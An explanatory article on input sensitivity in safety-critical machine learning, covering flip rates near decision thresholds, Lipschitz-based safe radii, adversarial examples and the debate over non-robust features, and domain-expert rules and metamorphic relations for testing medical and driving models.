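# Domain knowledge and input sensitivity in safety-critical machine learning

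## What input sensitivity is and when it becomes a safety problem

Input sensitivity is how much a machine-learning model's output changes when one of its inputs changes. A machine-learning model is a program that gets its rule for turning inputs into outputs from example data rather than from a programmer. It needs some sensitivity, because an estimate of a patient's risk from a blood test is useless if it stays the same whatever the blood contains. Sensitivity becomes a problem when the output changes sharply in response to a meaningless change in the input, or doesn't change in response to an important one. Either fault does little harm in a film recommender, but it can injure people in a heart monitor, a power grid, a car or an aircraft.

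Input sensitivity was a problem in computer-supported diagnosis long before machine learning reached the clinic. Spodick and Bishop (1997), in *Computer treason*, compared computer readings of electrocardiograms (traces of the heart's electrical activity) taken one minute apart. The two readings differed grossly in 36 of 92 pairs, or 39%. Campagner, Famiglini and colleagues (2022), in *Everything is Varied*, cite the result, rounded to 4 in 10, as a sign of this early weakness.

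A heart can change in a minute, so the 39% does not prove that the computer was wrong. *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions of AI‐Based Atrial Fibrillation Risk* (Hamada, Amemiya and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tokyo, gets closer to the cause. It tested a commercial electrocardiograph with a built-in AI program that uses a trace with normal rhythm to estimate the chance that the patient already has atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that comes and goes. The program reports this risk on a four-level scale. The researchers took two traces within four minutes from each of 149 patients, and the risk level changed in 76 of them (51%). It changed by one level in 69 cases, which the researchers regard as acceptable, and by two levels in seven. When they ran 60 stored traces through the program again, every result was the same, so the differences must come from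 the traces and not from randomness in the program.

Cardiologists see far less change over such short spans. In *Clinical added value of triplicate electrocardiograms*, Ewer, Ali and colleagues (2026) reviewed 505 sets of three traces, each set recorded within ten minutes. They noted a change in four sets, and each time it was a few extra beats. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the patients were different and the cardiologists were looking at rhythm and timing rather than estimating a hidden risk. Still, the rates suggest that a program can react to differences that a specialist would not notice or would consider unimportant.

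### Score, threshold and margin

A hypothetical hospital ward alarm uses a model with three inputs, or features: heart rate, temperature and blood potassium. The model computes a score between 0 and 1 from these features, and the alarm sounds when the score passes the decision threshold of 0.70. The margin of a case is the distance between its score and that threshold, so a patient who scores 0.69 has a margin of 0.01, while one who scores 0.30 has a margin of 0.40.

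Now suppose the laboratory repeats both potassium tests and each result comes back 0.1 units higher, a difference that ordinary laboratory error can produce. A change to an input, whatever its cause, is called a perturbation. This one adds 0.02 to both patients' scores, so the input sensitivity is the same for both, but only the first patient's alarm goes off. A tester therefore needs to know both how far the score moves and how many patients have scores close to the threshold. The flip rate, which is the share of cases whose decision changes under a stated perturbation, reflects both. If the repeat test changes the decision for 12 patients in 1,000, the flip rate is 1.2%. Potassium is then a fragile feature, meaning that a realistic change in its value that should not matter can change the decision.

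In medicine, "sensitivity" instead means the share of sick people whom a test correctly flags. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites an outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital alarm for a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model missed 67% of sepsis cases across 38,455 hospital stays, so its medical sensitivity was 33%. That figure doesn't show whether a patient's score would have jumped after a second temperature reading.

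Bellibatlu and colleagues use "sensitivity" differently in their framework, for the effect of moving the decision threshold while the inputs stay the same. On 99,492 hospital records of diabetes patients, encoding the same inputs differently changed almost nothing, while moving the threshold flipped up to 49.1% of decisions. A model with very low input sensitivity can therefore score high on what they call sensitivity.

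### Over-sensitivity and under-sensitivity

A model is over-sensitive when its output changes in response to an input change that is irrelevant to the task, as when the alarm sounds after a meaningless repeat test. Under-sensitivity is the opposite fault, in which the output stays the same when it should change. An example is a score that barely moves when the patient's potassium climbs from 4.5 to 7, a level that can stop the heart.

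One model can have both faults. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that deep neural networks, models built from many layers of simple computing units, reacted too much to changes that were irrelevant to the task and too little to a wide range of relevant changes. Reducing one fault can also worsen the other. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this on small images of handwritten digits, using a model with a mathematical guarantee: for 87% of the test images, changing each pixel's brightness by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, could not alter the model's answer. Tramèr and colleagues then redrew digits within that limit until people read a different digit. On the images edited by hand, the model agreed with the human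 readers in only 12% of cases, no better than guessing. The guarantee still held, but it covered changes that should have altered the answer.

A high average accuracy can hide both faults. An ordinary test set contains each case once, so it cannot show how the model's output would change if someone measured the same patient again. Dangerous values are also rare. If one patient in 200 has a dangerous potassium level, a model whose score does not depend on potassium may lose only half a percentage point of accuracy.

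Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, tested six of that year's leading models on medical exam questions with images and found under-sensitivity despite good scores. For 40 questions, they replaced the image with one that made a previously wrong option correct and left the text unchanged. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, though they acknowledge that some of the drop may come from replacement images that were harder to read. But on 175 questions that clinicians considered impossible to answer without the image, GPT-5 still got 37.7% right with the image removed, against 20% for guessing, so something other than the image was producing correct answers. Shuffling the answer options, a more familiar stress test, revealed little while the image was present. GPT-5's accuracy went from 66.3% to 70.9%, so a tester who had only shuffled options would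 have considered the model stable.

Newer models do much better but still show a gap. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, in families of four close variants. They kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. With four tries at each of the four variants, the share of families in which all sixteen answers were right averaged 85.8%. Part of the gap is due to randomness, since a language model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. But randomness cannot explain all of it. If errors were independent at a 97% success rate, all sixteen answers would be right only about 61% of the time. The errors evidently cluster on particular questions, which an average does not identify.

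### Error, natural variation and attack

Inputs change for different reasons. Campagner and colleagues distinguish measurement error from biological variation, the normal fluctuation of a person's values around their own average. A healthy person can fall on the healthy side of a model's threshold on Monday and on the other side on Tuesday without having become ill. Inputs can also be changed deliberately, and an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model err is called an adversarial example.

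Better measurement reduces the first problem but not the second. In the Tokyo study, shifting the chest electrodes up or down by one space between the ribs made jumps of two or three risk levels more frequent. Even with every electrode in its standard position, the risk level of 4 out of 30 participants still moved by two or three levels within about 15 minutes. According to Campagner and colleagues, adding more patients to the training data helps only marginally with variation within a person, unless the study measures the same people repeatedly.

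Statistical assurances about random error do not hold against an attacker. Averaging three readings shrinks random error, but it doesn't help if someone has tampered with all three, and a harmful combination of changes that would almost never occur by chance may be easy to find by search. Conversely, protection against attack does not carry over to ordinary disturbances. The textbook chapter *Safety* gives the example of a traffic-sign detector that can mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign because of small stickers, and can also fail because of fog, a tilted sign or an ageing camera. The chapter stresses the question "Robust against what?" because each of these disturbances needs its own definition of a "nearby" image.

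The same split exists in language models. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) argue that red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its weak points, provides little information about how models respond when ordinary patients word their questions differently. When they removed this variation by rewriting patients' messages in neutral clinical language, the models' lists of possible diagnoses became more plausible but left out more conditions that were highly likely or dangerous.

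### The discovery of adversarial examples

Tramèr and colleagues credit the research on adversarial examples to two 2013 papers, one by Christian Szegedy and colleagues and one by Battista Biggio and colleagues. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) includes a well-known demonstration on AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 helped to popularise deep learning. A faint pattern added to a photograph of a school bus makes AlexNet classify it as an ostrich, though the two photographs look identical to the human eye. An image has so many pixels that tiny changes to each can add up to a large change overall. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published a fast way to produce such images and trained networks on them as a defence. Much of the later work capped the size of the change and assumed that any change under the cap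 leaves the correct answer the same. This spared researchers from asking a person about every altered image, but the assumption failed in the experiment with the redrawn digits.

### Safety-critical systems and rare errors

A system is safety-critical if its failure or malfunction can harm its users, the public or the environment, or have other catastrophic consequences. Examples from the National Academies include flight controls, anti-lock brakes, power-grid control, ventilators and reactor shutdown systems. No such system is free of risk, but engineers call one safe when its risk, which depends on the frequency and severity of harm, is below a level that society accepts.

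Accuracy counts a missed cardiac arrest and a needless second look as one error each, regardless of severity. It also makes small error rates look harmless. An error rate of 5% is excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, whereas the National Academies say existing software standards make failure rates below one in a billion possible for critical subsystems. The comparison is rough, because a misread photograph and a failed subsystem are different units, but no plausible conversion would close a gap that large. Small rates also add up over many decisions. If the hypothetical ward alarm scores 500 patients once a minute, it makes 720,000 decisions a day. If 0.1% of those flip from one minute to the next for no reason, the alarm changes its decision 720 times a day, and nurses would soon stop listening to it.

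Whether a flip hurts anyone depends on how the model's output is used. The chapter *Safety* points out that a model cannot be unsafe by itself; harm occurs when a vehicle accelerates or a physician acts on the output. A fragile feature can be acceptable in an alarm that requests a repeat blood test before calling the emergency team, but not in a pump that adjusts a drug dose automatically. No model with a threshold can avoid flips entirely, because some cases will always lie close to the threshold.

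### Which small changes ought to matter

When a tester changes an input slightly and the output changes too, the model is at fault only if the right answer stayed the same, and the size of the change does not show whether it did. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels, but sliding the whole 3 a little to one side can alter more pixels than that and leave it a 3. They also proved that finding a measure of distance that always places inputs with the same meaning closer together than inputs with different meanings is as hard as solving the task perfectly. With such a measure, one could label any new input correctly by copying the label of its nearest known example. Testers therefore have to judge feature by feature whether a change alters the right answer, using domain knowledge, meaning what experts know about the task apart from the training data.

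Experts sometimes change their judgment when an input changes in a way that a tester assumed was irrelevant. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) tested the triage advice of language models on medical cases that researchers had rewritten with a different gender or tone. Clinicians judged both versions, and their majority verdict changed in roughly 10% to 23% of cases for gender and 9% to 27% for tone, depending on the rewrite and the question. Some of these changes may reflect ordinary disagreement among raters, and others may be correct, since the likelihood of many diseases differs between men and women. The researchers dropped these cases before scoring the models; otherwise they might have counted sound reactions as over-sensitivity.

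The heart traces from Tokyo pose the same difficulty. Whether a patient already has atrial fibrillation does not normally change within four minutes, so the estimated risk should not change either. This premise comes from cardiology, not from the traces. But Hamada and colleagues suggest that hearts prone to the condition may vary more from one moment to the next. If they are right, the difference between two traces is itself a symptom, and a designer who trained the program to disregard it would get a steadier output but lose some evidence about the disease.

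## How a small change in the input becomes a large change in the output

In the ward alarm, a small change flipped a decision because the patient's score was already close to the threshold. Other small changes move the score itself a long way. The cause may be the model's arithmetic, the formulas and software that prepare its inputs, or patterns that the model learned from its data and that no person would use.

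### Many tiny changes add up

A linear model, the simplest kind, computes a score by multiplying each input by a fixed weight and adding up the results. Suppose such a model has 10,000 inputs, such as the pixels of a 100-by-100 greyscale image, and each weight is either 0.01 or -0.01. Changing one input by 0.01 changes the score by 0.0001. But raising every input that has a positive weight by 0.01, and lowering every input that has a negative weight by the same amount, raises the score by 1.0, because all 10,000 changes increase it.

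Many models treat the score as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, and convert it into a probability. A score of −0.5 becomes a probability of 0.38 and a score of +0.5 becomes 0.62, so a shift of 1.0 can move a case from fairly unlikely to fairly likely.

Random errors of the same size barely change the output. If each input moves up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the effects cancel. The typical shift in the output is the effect of one input times the square root of the number of inputs, which for 10,000 inputs is 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01. The harmful combination shifts the output a hundred times as much, so a model can pass many tests with random noise and still fail when someone who knows the signs of its weights chooses the changes.

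In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed this sensitivity to linearity, at a time when many researchers blamed the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. They tested a linear model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they shifted each pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction made a mistake more likely. That shift is not tiny, but nearly all pixels in these images are either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digits easily. For GoogLeNet, a deep network that classifies photographs, a shift about as large as the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file was enough to change the answer.

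Deep networks are not linear as a whole, but designers build them from parts that behave linearly over wide ranges of input, because such parts are easier to train. When Goodfellow and colleagues pushed an image further in the harmful direction, the network's class scores changed in nearly straight lines. Training on digits with random noise helped little, which also fits this argument. The network trained this way still misread 86.2% of the attacked digits, compared with 89.4% for a network without such training. Averaging twelve separately trained networks also helped little, since an attack on the whole group still caused a 91.1% error rate.

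Even with many inputs, a small change to each one flips the decision only if the score is close enough to zero. If ordinary cases score 50 or −50, a shift of 1.0 flips none of them. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formula for the change required. To bring a linear score to zero, each input has to move by the size of the score divided by the sum of the weights' sizes, which is 100 in the example. A case with a score of 0.5 reaches zero when each input moves by 0.005, while a case with a score of 50 needs a change of 0.5 in every input, which anyone would see.

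Many natural errors are systematic. Dim light or a badly calibrated sensor shifts all the inputs in the same direction, and the score moves by the size of the shift times the signed sum of the weights. If positive and negative weights balance, the change is close to zero, but if all the weights are positive, a uniform shift of 0.01 has the full effect of 1.0. The effect also depends on the number of inputs. A ward alarm with three inputs adds up only three small changes, whereas a ten-second heart trace from 12 leads, sampled 500 times a second, contains 60,000 numbers.

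### Steep slopes and thin margins

A score can also jump because the model is steep in a single input. In the ward alarm, a change of 0.1 units in potassium moved the score by 0.02, a slope of 0.2 per unit. If the slope is the same everywhere, it takes a potassium error of 0.05 units to change the alarm for the patient with a margin of 0.01, and an error of 2 units for the patient with a margin of 0.40.

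The Lipschitz constant extends this calculation to models whose slope varies from place to place. It is a number L such that, for any two inputs x and x′, the scores differ by no more than L times the distance between the inputs:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

If a case has a score of 0.52, a threshold of 0.22 and L = 6, the margin is 0.30, and the decision can change only if the score moves by at least that much. An input change of size r moves the score by at most 6r, so no change smaller than 0.30 / 6 = 0.05 can flip the decision, whatever its direction. This distance, the margin divided by L, is the safe radius.

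*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) gave the first formal case-by-case guarantees. They are appealing because they require little computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that running the model once already yields the margin, so if L is known, the guarantee needs only a division. The guarantee covers stability, not correctness, so a model that is confidently wrong about a case stays wrong throughout the safe radius.

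A model that chooses among several classes produces one score per class, and L limits how far all the scores together can move, measured by the usual straight-line (Euclidean) distance. The gap between the top two scores closes fastest when the winning score falls and the runner-up rises by equal amounts, which closes it √2 times as fast as moving one score alone. The safe radius is therefore the gap divided by √2 × L, or about 0.035 for a gap of 0.30 and L = 6.

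The class with the second-highest score may also not be the most dangerous one to confuse with the correct answer. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a stop sign for which the network's nearest alternative is "no passing", while the dangerous alternative, "60 kph", is further away. A single safe radius for this sign depends on the distance to "no passing", which is the harmless confusion. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes a finer method, which computes a separate constant for the gap between the top class and each of the others. A tester could use it to calculate a radius for "60 kph" alone, but would need knowledge of traffic to recognise that this is the radius that matters.

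The guaranteed radius is often much smaller than the true one, because L is hard to find. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) point out in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* that computing it exactly is NP-hard, so exact methods become impractically slow on large networks. A quicker method is to multiply together the largest stretch that each layer can apply. Suppose one layer doubles a first quantity and halves a second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so the true constant is 1, but this method gives 2 × 2 = 4. For five such pairs it gives 1,024, while the true constant is still 1. With a margin of 0.30, the guaranteed radius shrinks from 0.30 to about 0.0003.

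*Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs* (2019) names this mismatch between layers as one reason for the overestimate. The other is that real data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, whereas L has to hold everywhere, even for impossible inputs such as a patient temperature of 400 degrees. Even among realistic cases, a single constant has to be large enough for the steepest point. The S-shaped curve that converts log-odds into probabilities is about five times as steep at 0.5 as at 0.95, so a global constant treats a clear case as if it were as sensitive as a doubtful one. Xu and Sivaranjani instead compute a constant for a small region around one case, which is close to the true slope when the region is small enough.

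Measuring slopes on test cases can underestimate the network's maximum slope, so it can reveal a dangerous slope but cannot rule one out. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) uses such measurements as a lower bound on the maximum slope and the product of the layers' maximum slopes as an upper bound.

Even when computed exactly, a safe radius describes only the worst direction. In the linear example with 10,000 inputs, a case with a score of 0.5 has a safe radius of 0.005 per input. Random errors ten times that size would typically move the score by 0.05, which is far too little to flip it. A small safe radius is therefore strong evidence that an attacker could flip the result, but only weak evidence that everyday noise would.

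Steep slopes often come from the training data. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) set a task that should be easy, telling almost white images from almost black ones, but gave a tenth of the images the wrong label. With white at +1 and black at −1, a simple linear rule for this task withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a deep network on 10,000 of the images until it reproduced 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change the network's answer on almost every test image. To fit two nearly identical white images with opposite labels, the network's score has to cross the threshold within the short distance between them. The network did not become this sensitive when Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels.

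### Features computed from other features

Designers often combine raw measurements into a more meaningful one before the model receives them, and this step can magnify errors. Time to collision, for example, is the gap to the car ahead divided by the closing speed. With a gap of 20 m and a closing speed of 0.5 m/s, it is 40 seconds. If the radar misreads the speed as 1.0 m/s, the calculated time drops to 20 seconds. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the same 0.5 m/s error changes it only from 2.0 to 1.9 seconds.

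Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so it is most sensitive to errors in closing speed when that speed is low. For small errors, each m/s of error changes the result by roughly the gap divided by the square of the closing speed. With a 20 m gap, that is 80 seconds at 0.5 m/s and 0.2 seconds at 10 m/s. This estimate breaks down near zero. When two cars keep almost the same distance, the measured closing speed may flicker between +0.1 and −0.1 m/s, and the time to collision then alternates between 200 and −200 seconds. At exactly zero, the time to collision is undefined and the software has to substitute a value.

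A brake that simply acts below 2 seconds would ignore the difference between 40 and 20 seconds, since neither is urgent. But in a learned model that gives the feature a weight of 0.05 per second, the misreading would move the score by 1.0, while a real and urgent fall from 3 seconds to 2 would move it by 0.05. The same formula can thus make a model over-sensitive in calm traffic and under-sensitive just before a crash. Using the inverse, closing speed divided by gap, removes this particular problem because it changes by 0.025 per second in both situations.

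Subtraction can also magnify a small error. Doctors looking for excess acid in the blood use the anion gap, which is sodium minus chloride minus bicarbonate (140 − 104 − 24 = 12). A 1% error in the sodium value changes the result by about 12%, because the subtraction removes most of the sodium value but none of its error. When calculating a rate of change, the effect of an error depends on the time between measurements. If a potassium result is wrong by 0.1 units and the previous test was 12 hours earlier, the error looks like a drift of less than 0.01 units an hour. If the previous test was five minutes earlier, the same error looks like an alarming climb of 1.2 units an hour.

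### Jumps in models and in data preparation

Some models, such as decision trees, have no slope to measure. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions and gives every case in the same final group the same score. Suppose one question is whether potassium is above 5.5, and the groups on either side score 0.30 and 0.75. If the alarm threshold is 0.70, a patient at 5.5 scores 0.40 below it, yet a result of 5.6 sets off the alarm. Such a model has no Lipschitz constant because an arbitrarily small change in potassium can raise the score by 0.45. For these models, the quantity to check is the input's distance from the nearest cut-off.

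Averaging many trees usually turns one big jump into many small ones, but it works less well when many trees have nearly the same cut-off. If 200 out of 500 trees have a cut-off between 5.5 and 5.6 and each of them jumps by 0.45 there, the average still jumps by 0.18. Shared cut-offs are quite possible in medicine, because where staff start treatment at a fixed value, the recorded outcomes may change abruptly at that value.

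Rounding creates cut-offs that are not in the model. Temperatures of 37.94 and 37.96 differ by less than any thermometer can reliably show, but rounded to one decimal they become 37.9 and 38.0, and a rule that defines fever as 38.0 or more counts only the second as fever. Computers also round numbers internally, so a safe radius derived for exact arithmetic needs a further check before it can be trusted on a real machine. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* addresses this problem.

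A categorical input cannot change by a small amount. If each diagnosis code has its own 0/1 input, a clerk's choice between two codes for the same illness determines which input becomes 1 and which stays at 0. If the software instead numbers the hospital's wards from 1 to 20, the input values for wards 3 and 4 are close together and those for wards 3 and 19 are far apart, although the numbers mean nothing. Such choices are not always harmful, as Bellibatlu and colleagues found with their diabetes records.

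When a blood sample is spoiled, many systems replace the missing result with a typical value. If a patient's potassium is 6.8 but the system fills in 4.2, the risk score falls when it should rise. Some models also receive an indicator that the value is missing. This indicator can itself become a predictor, because doctors order certain tests when they are already worried about a patient. The score may then change when someone orders the test, before there is a result.

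In language models, jumps in the output arise from the way the software splits text into tokens, which are often whole common words but may be fragments of rare ones. The software replaces each token with a number. A single typing error can turn one token into three or four, so a change that looks slight to the writer gives the model a different sequence. A slight change in spelling can also reverse the meaning, as with "hypokalaemia" (too little potassium) and "hyperkalaemia" (too much).

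### Predictive patterns that people do not use

The causes described so far are arithmetic and careless preparation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that much of the fragility comes from the data. Training rewards accuracy, so a model uses any pattern that predicts the right label, even one a person can't see. The paper uses "feature" to mean such a pattern, not a single input. With the two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its value times the label is positive on average. It is non-robust if the worst permitted change to each image can push that average below zero.

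"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether images contain patterns that people can't see but that help a network predict the class. The experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, the researchers picked another class at random, altered the pixels very slightly until an ordinary network classified the picture as that class, and relabelled it to match. A photograph of a dog might now be labelled "cat", so the training set looked mislabelled to any human. A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of normal, correctly labelled test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. It could hardly have learned this from the visible dogs and cats, so the slight alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

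In a stricter version, every image in a class was given the label of one particular other class, so that every dog, for instance, was labeled "cat". A network that learned from what people see would call real dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong, but the trained network still classified 43.7% of real images correctly.

Later that year, the online journal *Distill* published a set of replies. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) showed that the alterations in the random version also carried traces of visible patterns, which accounted for a small part of the accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues answered that the stricter version controls for this. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a model on unaltered images that were all mislabelled, and it also did well on normal tests. Wallace sees the original result as a special case of learning from another model's errors.

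Nakkiran went further in his objection and constructed alterations that fooled one network but not others trained for the same task. They fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for standard alterations. When he repeated the strict experiment with them, the new network classified 2.5% of the normal test set correctly, so these alterations contained nothing worth learning. They exploited flaws in a single network, which he called bugs. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful patterns, and that removing the bugs would leave in place the examples that do.

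Later evidence suggests that both sides were largely right. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the two experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%. They then separated the two kinds of weakness by showing each successful attack to four copies of the network trained from different random starting values. They counted an attack as exploiting a bug if the copies barely reacted. By their loosest measure, 64% of successful attacks exploited bugs when each pixel could change by one brightness step out of 255, but only 0.2% did when it could change by eight. Bugs were also easy to disturb. Cropping, flipping or slightly rotating images with alterations built not to fool the copies restored the right answer in about 86% of cases.

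It is less clear how useful the non-robust patterns are. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on them using four methods, three of which learn from images without labels. In the worst of the four, the non-robust patterns gave 31% of the accuracy that the same method reached with ordinary photographs, while robust ones gave 79%. They conclude that the non-robust patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This weakens the claim that the patterns are fundamental to the data, but a hospital's model trained with labels may still rely on them.

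Medical images also contain these invisible, fragile patterns. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random version of the experiment on five collections. Networks trained only on the patterns reached 59% accuracy on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. The paper does not report the stricter version, so some of this accuracy may come from leakage. In a second experiment, which matters more in practice, the researchers trained other networks to ignore the patterns. Accuracy fell from 89% to 76% on ordinary tissue slides but rose from 25% to 46% on slides with blur, noise or altered contrast. A developer who tested only on ordinary slides would therefore have picked the network that did worse on degraded ones. Accuracy on degraded images rose in every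 collection except pneumonia. The images were only 32 pixels wide and the damage was artificial, so the figures will not carry over to a hospital scanner.

A newer explanation applies the accumulation argument to the concepts a network represents internally. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the observation that networks represent more concepts than they have internal dimensions. The concepts must therefore overlap, so activating one slightly activates others. On normal inputs, few concepts are active and the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 200 concepts each overlap with a target concept by 0.05 and the attacker raises each by 0.1, the target rises by 1.0.

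Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea in small artificial networks where they could control the overlap between features. The attacks found by a search program closely matched the directions the theory predicted, with a similarity of at least 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. As the networks' internal arrangements became more alike, the share of attacks that carried over from one network to another rose from 5% to 98%. They regard overlap as sufficient for fragility but not necessary. Gorton and Lewis think it may be the main cause, though they concede that nobody can yet adjust the overlap in a realistic network and observe the effect.

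### What an expert can foresee

A road engineer can find the weakness in time to collision by working through the formula by hand, before a model exists. Most of the jumps can also be found by inspection. A laboratory technician knows how values are rounded and why samples go missing, and a programmer can list every cut-off in a decision tree. But data is still needed to find out how many patients lie close to a cut-off.

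Domain knowledge is less useful for predicting a model's sensitivity when many inputs are involved. A radiologist can say that a change of scanner brightens the whole image, but whether the effects on the output add up or cancel depends on the signs of the model's weights. Similarly, a doctor may know which diagnoses in the records are unreliable, and so where fitting them might have made the model's output change sharply with its input. How sharply it changes still has to be computed or measured.

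Invisible patterns are the hardest to anticipate, although perhaps not all of them are meaningless. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that some are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers, and an expert might identify those once a test has revealed them. An expert cannot recognise a bug in this way if it depends on the random values from which training started. Two copies of a model with the same design, data and accuracy can have different bugs, so a developer who retrains a model has to repeat the search for fragile inputs.

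## Deciding which changes should alter the answer

A search for fragile inputs finds small changes that greatly alter the output, and some of those alterations are correct. If a patient's potassium rises from 5 to 7, the risk score should jump, because the ward alarm is there to flag such changes. A tester who counted every large reaction as a fault would end up favouring models that ignore their inputs. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) describe the extreme case of a model that no perturbation can affect but that is useless because it gives every input the same answer.

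In *A.I. Robustness*, Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 370 papers and found no agreed definition of robustness. Most of the papers proposed better algorithms, and only a minority drew on human knowledge, although someone who knows the task has to say how a model should react when its input changes.

### Rules that a tester can check

Expert knowledge becomes testable once it takes the form of a rule about two inputs, an original case x and a changed case x′, and the scores f(x) and f(x′) that the model gives them. For the ward alarm, such rules might look like this:

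| What the expert knows | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| The change must not matter | A repeat test of the same blood gives a potassium value 0.1 higher | f(x′) and f(x) differ by at most a tolerance t |
| The change can push the risk only one way | Potassium rises from 5.5 to 6.0 and nothing else changes | f(x′) ≥ f(x) |
| The change matters a great deal | Potassium rises from 4.5 to 7 | f(x′) − f(x) ≥ m, a required minimum |
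| The combination cannot occur | The lower blood pressure reading exceeds the upper one | The tester discards the case |

The constant model passes the tests in the first two rows because its scores never differ and never fall. It fails only the test with the required minimum, so a test suite made up entirely of "this must not matter" rules would pass a model that ignores its input.

Many measurements can be dangerous when they are too high or too low. A systolic blood pressure of 120 is ordinary, but 75 may mean shock and 220 may mean a hypertensive emergency. The rule "higher pressure, higher risk" would wrongly fail a sound model for raising its risk score as the pressure fell from 120 to 75. The expert can instead write two rules. Below 100, a further fall must not lower the risk score, and above 160, a further rise must not lower it. No rule applies between 100 and 160 because the safest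 pressure differs from patient to patient.

Links between features limit which changes a tester may try. For example, a tester who raises sodium by 5 and leaves chloride and bicarbonate alone must also raise the anion gap by 5. Otherwise the input describes a patient who cannot exist, and the model's output reveals little about how it would respond to real ones.

Polavaram, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Awareness and Interpretability of Rare Occurrences*, wrote rules of this kind in formal logic for street scenes. One rule flags any traffic sign that is part of a vehicle and hides much of it. In a demonstration, a small stop-sign patch made an object detector miss a large vehicle. A second vision program still recognised the patch as a traffic sign, so the rule flagged the scene. The researchers give no error rates. Odd combinations can be real, since American school buses carry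 stop signs on folding arms. A rule like this should therefore prompt a closer look rather than an automatic rejection.

### Finding errors without knowing the right answer

Nobody knows whether a given patient's risk is 0.34 or 0.41, so a tester can't check the alarm's scores one by one. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. The rules in the table avoid this problem because a doctor doesn't need to know the exact risk at either value to be sure that a rise in potassium from 5.5 to 7 does not make a patient safer.

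A rule that links two runs of a program in this way is a metamorphic relation. T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed the idea in 1998, as Terragni (2026) recounts in *From Untestable to Testable*. *Gimitest* (2026) gives the formal version. For a program P and any two inputs x and y:

r_i(x, y) ⇒ r_o(P(x), P(y))

If the inputs satisfy the relation r_i, the outputs must satisfy the relation r_o. In the potassium example, r_i is "y is the same patient as x with potassium raised from 5.5 to 7", and r_o is "P(y) is at least P(x)". *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) illustrates the idea with a search engine, which should return more results for "software" than for "software testing". The tester can check this without knowing how many pages match either query.

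If a doctor writes one rule and a program applies it to 10,000 patient records, the result is 10,000 tests that nobody had to label. If the rule is right, each violation proves that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, though not which one. Passing proves much less, because a model that overstates every patient's risk by 0.1 can still satisfy every rule in the table. *Gimitest* notes that such rules are necessary for correctness but not sufficient.

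### Semantic-feature robustness

With images, experts talk about features that the model never receives as separate inputs. A driving instructor can say that the colour of the car ahead is irrelevant, but the model receives only pixels. A tester therefore needs a tool, such as an image generator, that changes one meaningful property and leaves the rest of the scene alone. If Δ(x, f) stands for image x with feature f changed, and N for the model, then semantic-feature robustness means that for every image x and every feature f in a chosen set:

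N(x) = N(Δ(x, f))

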